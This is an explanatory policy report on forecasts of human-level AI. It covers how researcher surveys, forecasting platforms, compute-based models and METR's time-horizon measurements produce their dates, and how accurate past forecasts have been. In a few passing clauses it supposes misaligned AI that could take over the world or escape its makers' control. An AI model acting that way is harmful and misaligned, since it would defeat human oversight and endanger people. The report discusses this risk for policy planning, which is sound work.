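# Using forecasts of AI development to inform policy when the arrival and effects of human-level AI are highly uncertain

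## What is being forecast, and how large is the uncertainty?

Forecasts of AI development are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, how soon people will use it widely, and how that use will affect the economy, security and everyday life. Governments need these estimates because most of the actions they can take on AI require years. A safety regulator needs a statute, a budget and trained staff before it can inspect anything. Retraining helps workers only if the courses open before the jobs disappear, and a research programme that starts today will produce its first doctorates around the end of the decade.

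Forecasts of advanced AI can differ by about two decades. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has given a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Both forecasts appear in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord. If a minister legislates for Amodei's date and Erdil is right, the law may burden useful products for two decades with little benefit. If the minister plans for 2045 and Amodei is right, the law will come after the systems it should have governed.

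### Which level of AI?

Human-level AI is AI that performs most cognitive work at least as well as people. Many sources call it artificial general intelligence (AGI). The definition leaves open which work counts, how much of it is "most", and whether the people in the comparison are ordinary workers or the best in their field.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, shows that forecasters define human-level AI differently. In OpenAI's charter, the threshold is the ability to do most economically valuable work. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in a survey published in 2016, asked about "high-level machine intelligence" that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Katja Grace and colleagues later used the same term in their surveys of AI researchers,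 but required unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, compares AI with top human experts rather than typical people. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines "top-expert-dominating AI" as AI that is at least as good as those experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues instead adapted the test batteries that psychologists use on people. On a scale where 100 percent matches a well-educated adult, they scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent, with serious gaps in long-term memory.

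Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the industrial revolution, so the term is defined by impact rather than skill. Ord's looser working definition is AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and would be powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers did not intend. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is close to the wording in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

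These levels may not arrive in order. AI that is excellent at research but poor at most other jobs could transform society before anyone agrees to call it human-level. Sarma and colleagues also warn that systems well short of general intelligence might pose serious risks in hacking, biological research or persuasion, so a government that waits for "AGI" before examining those risks may start too late.

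### Demonstration, deployment and transformation

Even two forecasters who agree on the level of AI can be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages:

- **Capability existence:** a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Operational deployment:** widely used products and workflows include the ability, but broad social effects have not yet appeared.
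- **Societal transformation:** AI begins to have measurable effects, on a large scale, on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

Computer scientists mostly forecast when AI will have a capability, while economists mostly forecast when AI will transform the economy. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

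The length of the gaps is disputed. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the manufacturing sector. Software spreads faster. The chatbot ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sufficiently capable AI might also help to deploy itself, which electric power could not do. The right stage to watch depends on the decision. A dangerous ability can matter as soon as it exists in one laboratory, but governments can usually wait for effects to appear in statistics before changing labour and education policy.

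Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the latest forecasts, notes that people sometimes use "timelines" to refer to another date, the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. This is the real deadline for policy, but hardly anyone publishes a probability curve for it.

Changing the definition of human-level AI can move the forecast date by decades. In the survey that Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116, 69 years later, for "full automation of labor". Sarma and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability, so the two questions concern different stages. The other is that the gap is an effect of wording. The second is less comfortable, because a world where machines do every task better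 and more cheaply than people sounds a lot like a world where machines can do every job. Under either explanation, a minister learns very little from the date 2047 without knowing which question respondents were asked.

In wargames in 2024, participants' policy recommendations also varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed they had.

### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. It should be expressed as a probability distribution, a curve that spreads the chance of arrival over the possible dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, publishes such a curve for top-expert-dominating AI, and Ord uses it to show how much a single date leaves out. The curve is evidently the one from January 2026 that accompanies AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed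 since AI 2027*.

Kokotajlo's curve peaks in 2028, the most likely single year (the mode), but he gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. The median, the date with half the probability on each side, was 2030. The 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, with a 10 percent chance of arrival before it and another 10 percent after it.

The curve is also skewed, with a long tail on the right, because AI that does not yet exist cannot arrive before today but can arrive very late. This tail makes the median later than the peak.

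Ord divides the spread into American presidential terms to make it easier to grasp. The current term gets 28 percent, the next one 35 percent, the one after that 13 percent, and all later terms together 24 percent. Even the most likely term, the next one, has only about a one in three chance of being right. Ord's own distribution, for transformative AI, is even broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview from July, Ord still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

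Newspapers have already mixed up these statistics. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project complained that several of them, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, had compared the peak of its old forecast with the output of a new model at median settings. Those settings were also not Kokotajlo's but those of his colleague Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI was 2028 in April 2025 and had since moved to December 2030. That is a real delay, but a shift of two or three years inside an interval more than twenty years wide does not refute the earlier forecast.

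### The forecast of November 2026

Since then the group has reversed direction, moving its medians for top-expert-dominating AI about a year and a half earlier in April 2026. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, moved them earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. On the January curve, that chance was between 10 and 27 percent, because the curve passed 10 percent during 2027 and reached 27 percent in 2028.

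| Forecast | Level of AI | Dates and probabilities | Assumption about policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, January 2026, as Ord reports it | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Peak 2028 (27% by then); median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 | Unclear |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years | None stated |
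| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | At least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

The last column matters because part of the shift between January and November could come from a change in the question, though the forecasters themselves mainly credit new evidence. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group had never been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing progress, and some members had assumed that they did not. In August it decided that all its forecasts would describe progress at the fastest technically feasible pace.

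The evidence came from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. METR estimated that since October 2025 the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI now causes about 80 percent of the extra speed. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which is consistent with Lifland and colleagues' figure that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Less than three months earlier, they had put the probability of that outcome below 4 percent even in their most aggressive model.

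The rise in scores is based on a published curve, but the 80 percent figure is a guess, as METR acknowledged. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the assessment, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for judging its main conclusions, saying that publication could help other developers speed up their own research. Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the change but still puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly under 50 percent.

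There is less doubt about what AI can do in late 2026 than about what comes next. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI writes their experimental code and monitors the runs, and some give AI agents ten ideas at once to build and test. Early results in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* show Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matching human experts in "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running, at least on tasks with checkable answers. An article in *Nature* argued in February that the best systems already counted as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher but calls the point debatable, and compares the concept to a cloud on a mountain, which is easy to see from a distance but has an edge that is hard to find from inside the mist.

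### Risk and deep uncertainty

Even if a government knew when human-level AI would arrive, it would not know what the AI would do. It might speed up medicine and science, put many people out of work, escape its makers' control, or do several of these together. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two questions that people often treat as one: how soon AI will fully automate AI research, and whether progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. Davidson takes the METR findings as strong evidence on the first question but only moderate evidence on the second.

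A government also could not learn from the date what its own policy could change. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening is little help in judging whether a given action would change that chance. The November forecast, for example, assumes that nobody slows development on purpose, so a minister cannot use it to estimate the effect of a slowdown.

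In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the chances, from uncertainty, where they cannot. The arrival of a technology without precedent is closer to uncertainty than to a risk such as the roll of a die.

Analysts call uncertainty "deep" when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that connects actions to results, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. Human-level AI meets all three conditions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and see the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. They add that a government official and a venture capitalist could accept the same forecast and still want different policies, because they weigh security against innovation differently.

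The subject is deeply uncertain even though forecasters publish percentages. Kokotajlo's 27 percent, for example, is a considered judgement, and there are no past arrivals of human-level AI to check it against. Ord does not think this rules out probabilities, and argues that the right response to lasting disagreement among well-informed people is a single broad distribution. A narrow one gives almost no weight to the chance that one's equally capable peers see things more clearly. Ord suggests that simply mixing the experts' distributions would be a reasonable approach for a planner.

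A mixture needs weights, however, and the experts do not agree on those either. If one forecaster gives a 50 percent chance of human-level AI before 2028 and another gives 5 percent, equal weights produce 27.5 percent. Giving the first forecaster four times as much weight as the second produces 41 percent, and reversing those weights produces 14 percent.

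## How are forecasts of AI development made?

How much weight a forecast deserves depends partly on how the forecaster made it. Most published forecasts of human-level AI use one of four methods: surveying AI researchers, pooling the estimates of many forecasters online, modelling how AI ability depends on computing power, or extending a measured trend. Their central estimates range from the late 2020s to 2116. Some of that spread comes from differences in definition, and much of the rest comes from the methods, because each relies on an assumption that forecasters cannot test with that method's own data.

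### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey, which Grace and colleagues ran in the autumn of 2023. They wrote to researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered, about 15 percent of those contacted. A journal published the results in 2025, but the answers are three years old and predate AI agents that can work through a task lasting hours.

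Some respondents gave the probability that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better than people, would exist by certain dates. Others gave the years by which the probability would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve puts the probability at 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047.

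People asked for the probability of arrival by fixed dates tend to imply a later arrival than people asked for the dates that match fixed probabilities, though both versions of the question should produce the same curve. The team therefore used both versions and combined the answers.

A much larger framing effect separates the 2047 date from the 2116 date for "full automation of labor", a question that 774 people answered. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", which counts against the RAND review's suggestion that deployment explains the gap. The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate will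 probably give a late date.

The gap has also appeared in three surveys, so it is not an accident of one year's sample. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey in the series, in which 352 researchers gave AI a 50 percent chance of being able to do all tasks within 45 years and all jobs within 122 years, a gap of 77 years. The gap was 104 years in the 2022 survey and 69 years in the 2023 survey.

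Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents' central forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and their forecast for full automation moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the surveys, so respondents had good reason to update. But if their forecast could move 13 years in one year, they did not know the date well beforehand, and they probably do not know it well now. Surveying AI researchers also assumes that people who are good at building AI systems are good at predicting them, which is a separate skill.

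The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to fix some of these weaknesses with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Each month the institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Because many of the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can tell whether a shift in the results comes from people changing their minds or from different people answering. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, much smaller changes than in the Grace surveys.

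The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. In April and May 2026, the experts' median forecast for the arrival of such a system was 2050.

The 2050 date is easy to misread because panelists named a year on the assumption that AGI would arrive before 2100. If a panelist gives AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving this century and names 2050 as the midpoint, the panelist's probability of AGI by 2050 is 40 percent, not 50. In November 2025, critics pointed out that the institute had reported answers to a similar question as ordinary probabilities, and the institute corrected its wording. The question also counts AGI as having arrived when more than half the panel agrees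 that it exists. A vote is a reasonable test because no instrument can measure whether AGI exists, but it means that panelists are forecasting when their colleagues will agree as well as how the technology will develop.

### Crowd platforms and prediction markets

On a crowd forecasting platform, anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time, so the combined estimate can respond to news within hours. Metaculus, the best-known platform, combines its members' forecasts, gives more weight to recent ones, and scores each member once the outcome is known. In prediction markets, people instead trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability.

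Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus need questions that an outsider can settle without much argument, which affects what the forecasts measure. People who cite "the Metaculus date for AGI" usually mean the forecast for Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). That question requires a single system to pass as human in a two-hour conversation by text, image and audio, with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine. The same system must also do well on exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems, and direct a robot to assemble a model car.

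These tests for human-level AI can give both false negatives and false positives. A system that could do nearly all office work would fail if it could not build the car. Another system might pass every test and still be unable to run a project for a month.

In the second half of 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of 8 November 2030 for the arrival of general AI, with the middle half of the distribution running from March 2028 to October 2036. The median for "weakly general" AI, which has easier tests, was September 2027. The median for general AI was April 2030 in February 2025 and rose to October 2033 by October 2025, before returning to 2030. Between February 2025 and the second half of 2026, the middle half of the distribution narrowed from eleven and a half years to eight and a half.

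A prediction market can give a very different date for the same question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus criteria, and in April 2026 its expected year was 2036. Some of the difference arises because Manifold displays the mean rather than the median. If 2028, 2030 and 2080 are equally likely arrival dates, the median is 2030 but the mean is 2046. The market is also small, and its traders use play money.

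Pooling forecasts works when people's errors are independent and cancel out. Errors in AI forecasts may not be independent, because forecasters read the same charts and commentary, and a mistake in a popular chart can skew all their forecasts in the same direction. Forecasters also have weak incentives to be accurate about distant events. Someone who is wrong about 2040 will not lose points until 2040, and a real-money trader would have to tie up funds for years for winnings that might matter little in an economy transformed by AI.

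The questions about AGI's economic effects, which would be most useful to a finance minister, also attract the fewest forecasters. Metaculus members expect the American employment-to-population ratio to be 39.7 percent five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60 percent in recent years, but only 28 people contributed to that estimate. Only 35 contributed to the forecast that the world economy would then be growing by 7.4 percent a year.

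### Models built on computing power

A compute-based model breaks the forecast into quantities that people can estimate separately, such as the price of chips, the size of budgets and the efficiency of algorithms. The classic example is the "biological anchors" report that Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2020. It forecast transformative AI in four steps:

1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative system with the algorithms of 2020, using biology as a guide.
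2. Reduce that amount each year as algorithms improve.
3. Estimate how much compute the biggest developer could afford each year, from chip prices and willingness to spend.
4. For each year, add up the probability of all the estimates from step 1 that would be affordable by then.

The anchors range from about 10²⁴ operations, the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, to about 10⁴¹, the computation performed by all our ancestors' nervous systems over evolutionary history. The higher figure is a hundred million billion times the lower one. Cotra put most of the weight between these extremes, on estimates for training a neural network of about the brain's capacity, and reached a median of about 2050. In 2022, Cotra moved the median to about 2040.

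Developers have since trained models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and transformative AI did not appear when they passed that mark. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight, so this does not refute the report, but it shows how much the forecast depends on the weight given to each anchor. The method assumes that compute is the main obstacle and that biology shows roughly how much is enough. It also leaves out AI speeding up AI research, which now dominates the debate.

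The AI Futures Model is built around the feedback between AI capabilities and AI research. Its basic quantity is effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a developer has four times as much compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute rises twelvefold. In the model, more effective compute produces more capable AI, which takes over more of the coding and later more of the choice of experiments. This improves the algorithms and raises effective compute again.

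AI Futures Project uses this loop to forecast when AI will reach a series of milestones, ending with superintelligence. The first is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The December 2025 version predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the group's model for *AI 2027* did, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before then.

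To forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive, the model needs a threshold of ability, which the group originally took from METR's time horizons. AI Futures Project explained that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had changed two inputs. He cut the estimated doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the task length that an Automated Coder must handle with 80 percent reliability from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Together with some new data, these changes moved the median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The threshold is a judgement about how much ability is enough, whereas the doubling time is at least roughly a measurement.

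An even more important parameter describes whether each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the one before. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), plausible values of this single parameter, out of 33 in the model, can move the forecast date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

The forecasters acknowledged this problem in August, when their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* called the method's weaknesses "huge" and questioned whether any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They now prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers at the leading companies. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the excess over normal speed is 0.5. Doubling that excess once makes them 2 times as fast, and doubling it again makes them 3 times as fast. The forecasters continue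 the trend until uplift reaches the level expected of an Automated Coder, and use company revenue as a further check.

Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's simpler model, tried to find out how much of the result survives with only eight parameters. Its central equation for research output is:

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

Here L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute raise output. As f rises, the same people concentrate on fewer remaining tasks. Automating half the tasks doubles the labour available for each of the others but does not double output, because researchers also need compute for experiments. With α at 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, automating half the tasks raises output by only 15 percent, and automating 99 percent multiplies it by 2.5.

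Even so, the model's median date for automating more than 99 percent of AI research is 2032. Better algorithms and more compute make further automation possible. When Kwa wrote in February, algorithms were becoming about five times as efficient each year, and compute was growing 2.6-fold a year. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

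Kwa took many of the inputs from other timelines models and calls them "basically educated guesses", so the agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it would be if their inputs were independent. Nobody can properly test Kwa's model on earlier years, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

The November evidence allows one rough check. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Under Kwa's equation, AI would have to have automated more than three-quarters of research work to produce that speed-up, even with α at the top of its range. Kwa assumed 25 to 50 percent for January 2026. Either automation has advanced very quickly this year, labour matters more than the equation implies, or the 1.7 estimate is too high.

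The AI Futures group takes the estimate seriously for now. In November it forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This replaced its August forecast, in which Kokotajlo, the member who expected one soonest, gave a 50 percent chance of arrival before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

### Trend extrapolation and METR's time horizons

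The simplest quantitative method is to find a measure that has grown steadily and extend the trend. For AI, the usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The time horizon indicates how difficult a task the system can complete, not how long the system takes, so a system with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a skilled human two hours.

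*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the human time rises, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

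In May 2026, METR warned that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable because the test had too few tasks that the newest models could not do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported results in November on a harder set of tasks. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

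Growth was slower in earlier years. In January, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of about six and a half months (196.5 days) since 2019 and a little over four months (130.8 days) since 2023. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was about seven months.

Forecasters extend the trend by dividing the target length by the present horizon, working out how many doublings that ratio represents, and multiplying by the doubling time. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times the present horizon of 27 hours, or 2.6 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times the present horizon, or 6.2 doublings.

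| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | About 9 months (August 2027) | About 18 months (May 2028) |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | About 22 months (September 2028) | About 43 months (June 2030) |

The forecast date for the year-long task shifts by 21 months depending on which period of past data is extended. The time horizon from which the forecast starts is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.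 This is equal to 1.2 doublings and would move every date in the table by about four months in the fast case and eight in the slow one.

### Why a long time horizon is not human-level AI

The dates in the table are estimates of when an AI system might complete half of a set of very long software tasks if the trend continues. They are not forecasts of human-level AI. Most jobs would require a person to succeed at more than half of their month-long projects.

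The human comparison is also weaker than it sounds. METR's testers start each task unfamiliar with the project, as a new hire or freelancer would, and an employee who already knows it would often finish sooner. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has written down.

METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If the horizon in some occupation is a hundred times shorter than in software and grows at the same rate, that occupation is 6.6 doublings, or two to four years, behind software. If it grows more slowly, the delay is longer and can't be calculated from the software trend.

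Judgement is one area where AI lags. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, a task its own researchers do. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of the designs useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

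Each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of human time. It found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons may have come from models passing through this range, where difficulty barely rises. Nobody yet knows whether difficulty levels off again, or rises steeply, between tasks that take a week and tasks that take a year.

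The best evidence on the gap between tests and real work comes from AI companies. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described how the company's researchers use AI agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents finished 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model. The 46 percent success rate suggests a 50 percent horizon of roughly three hours on this work, about a ninth of METR's estimate of 27 hours.

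The gap widens at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google, using the horizon at 80 percent success. For 1 September, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, while the OpenAI data imply about 12 minutes and the Google data about 9 minutes. The gap exists partly because the extrapolation describes the best model anywhere. When Naam matched the models, the extrapolated horizons were still 33 and 41 times as long as those implied by the companies' data.

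If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, AI would reach a given horizon in real work five doublings after reaching it in tests, a delay of 18 months at the fast rate or about three years at the slow one. More seriously, Naam found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. If that continues, real-world horizons will fall further and further behind test horizons, and the table will be of little use for predicting effects on employment.

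Four months is a short period, however, and Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI ability rather than from METR's own tests. Some tasks that employees give to AI may be impossible for anyone, and employees probably delegate harder work as their tools improve, which could hide progress. Anthropic may also be well ahead of both companies, and it has published less about its internal work.

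### A trend that changes its own speed

The extrapolation in the table assumes a fixed doubling time, but AI that speeds up AI research would shorten it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore matters for every method in this section. Its main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR got its estimate of 1.9 by comparing how fast Anthropic's models improved on the index before and after October 2025.

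*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR warned that Anthropic's relatively slow earlier growth, or models fitted too closely to the benchmarks, could have inflated the estimate. Overall, it judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

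Evidence from unreleased models can change estimates of how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump when Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace. That reading is hard to sustain once internal models are included. An outsider who saw only the released products would have had much less reason to think the pace had changed.

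The cause is harder to establish than the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, but its guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it is based on weaker evidence, including interviews with roughly 15 employees. Staff disagreed about how much AI had helped. Some answers in informal polls were as high as a factor of 12, but METR gave them little weight because respondents had not thought about them for long, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR also found that AI had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on its own.

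The evidence also does not show that AI progress has accelerated in general. The index covers tasks with checkable answers, and Epoch AI found that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can train models intensively in those fields because a computer can check the answers.

Small changes in the doubling time add up over several doublings. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10 percent less time than the one before, AI would reach the year-long task in about 17 months instead of 22. If each doubling takes 10 percent more time, it would take about 29 months. Much of the evidence that could help distinguish these cases remains inside the companies.

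## How accurate have AI forecasts been, and are they good enough for policy?

Nobody can fully score a forecast of human-level AI before such AI arrives, but forecasters have a record on smaller questions, such as next year's best score on a benchmark (a standard test of AI ability) or next year's revenue at the largest developers. On those questions, most have expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. The main exceptions, *AI 2027* and the heads of AI companies, mostly predicted advances somewhat too early.

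### Early predictions

In 2015, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published an analysis of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. According to Sarma and colleagues, Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish the experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from older predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away, whatever the year. A date that always stays the same distance from the present carries almost no information about the technology. However, the dataset was small, and most of the predictions were informal and vague about what would count as success.

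Since 2020, forecasters have begun reacting to events. Those on Metaculus expected AGI to be about 50 years away in 2020, but about seven years away in early 2026.

Forecasts of specific test scores are easier to check. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest on AI benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be 12.7 percent in June 2022, but it was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, which has exam questions from 57 subjects, they expected 57.1 percent and the result was 67.5 percent. They underestimated progress on both of these language model tests, but slightly overestimated progress on image recognition that can withstand deliberate tampering.

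### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute found the same error in a larger group. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts in AI, biology, climate and nuclear weapons spent months in 2022 forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

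On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts had given them 24.6 percent. For the scores that AI reached on three tests, superforecasters had given probabilities of 9.3 percent on MATH, 7.2 percent on MMLU and 20.1 percent on QuALITY, a reading test, while experts had given 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent. In July 2025 AI systems also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome that superforecasters had put at 2.3 percent and experts at 8.6 percent.

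There were only four questions, and all of them depended on language models getting better at reading and reasoning, so anyone who missed that development would have missed on every question. General pessimism about technology doesn't explain the result, because the same people were far too optimistic about green technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

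Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did no better than extending the trend. A ministry that commissions forecasts should therefore pool several of them and, if the result departs from the trend, ask why.

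### Results from the expert panel

The institute's monthly expert panel is too new to have much of a track record. The most detailed scoring so far comes from one of its members, Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel had expected a lower score. AI had already reached 40 percent by the end of 2025, and it reached 94 percent in September 2026.

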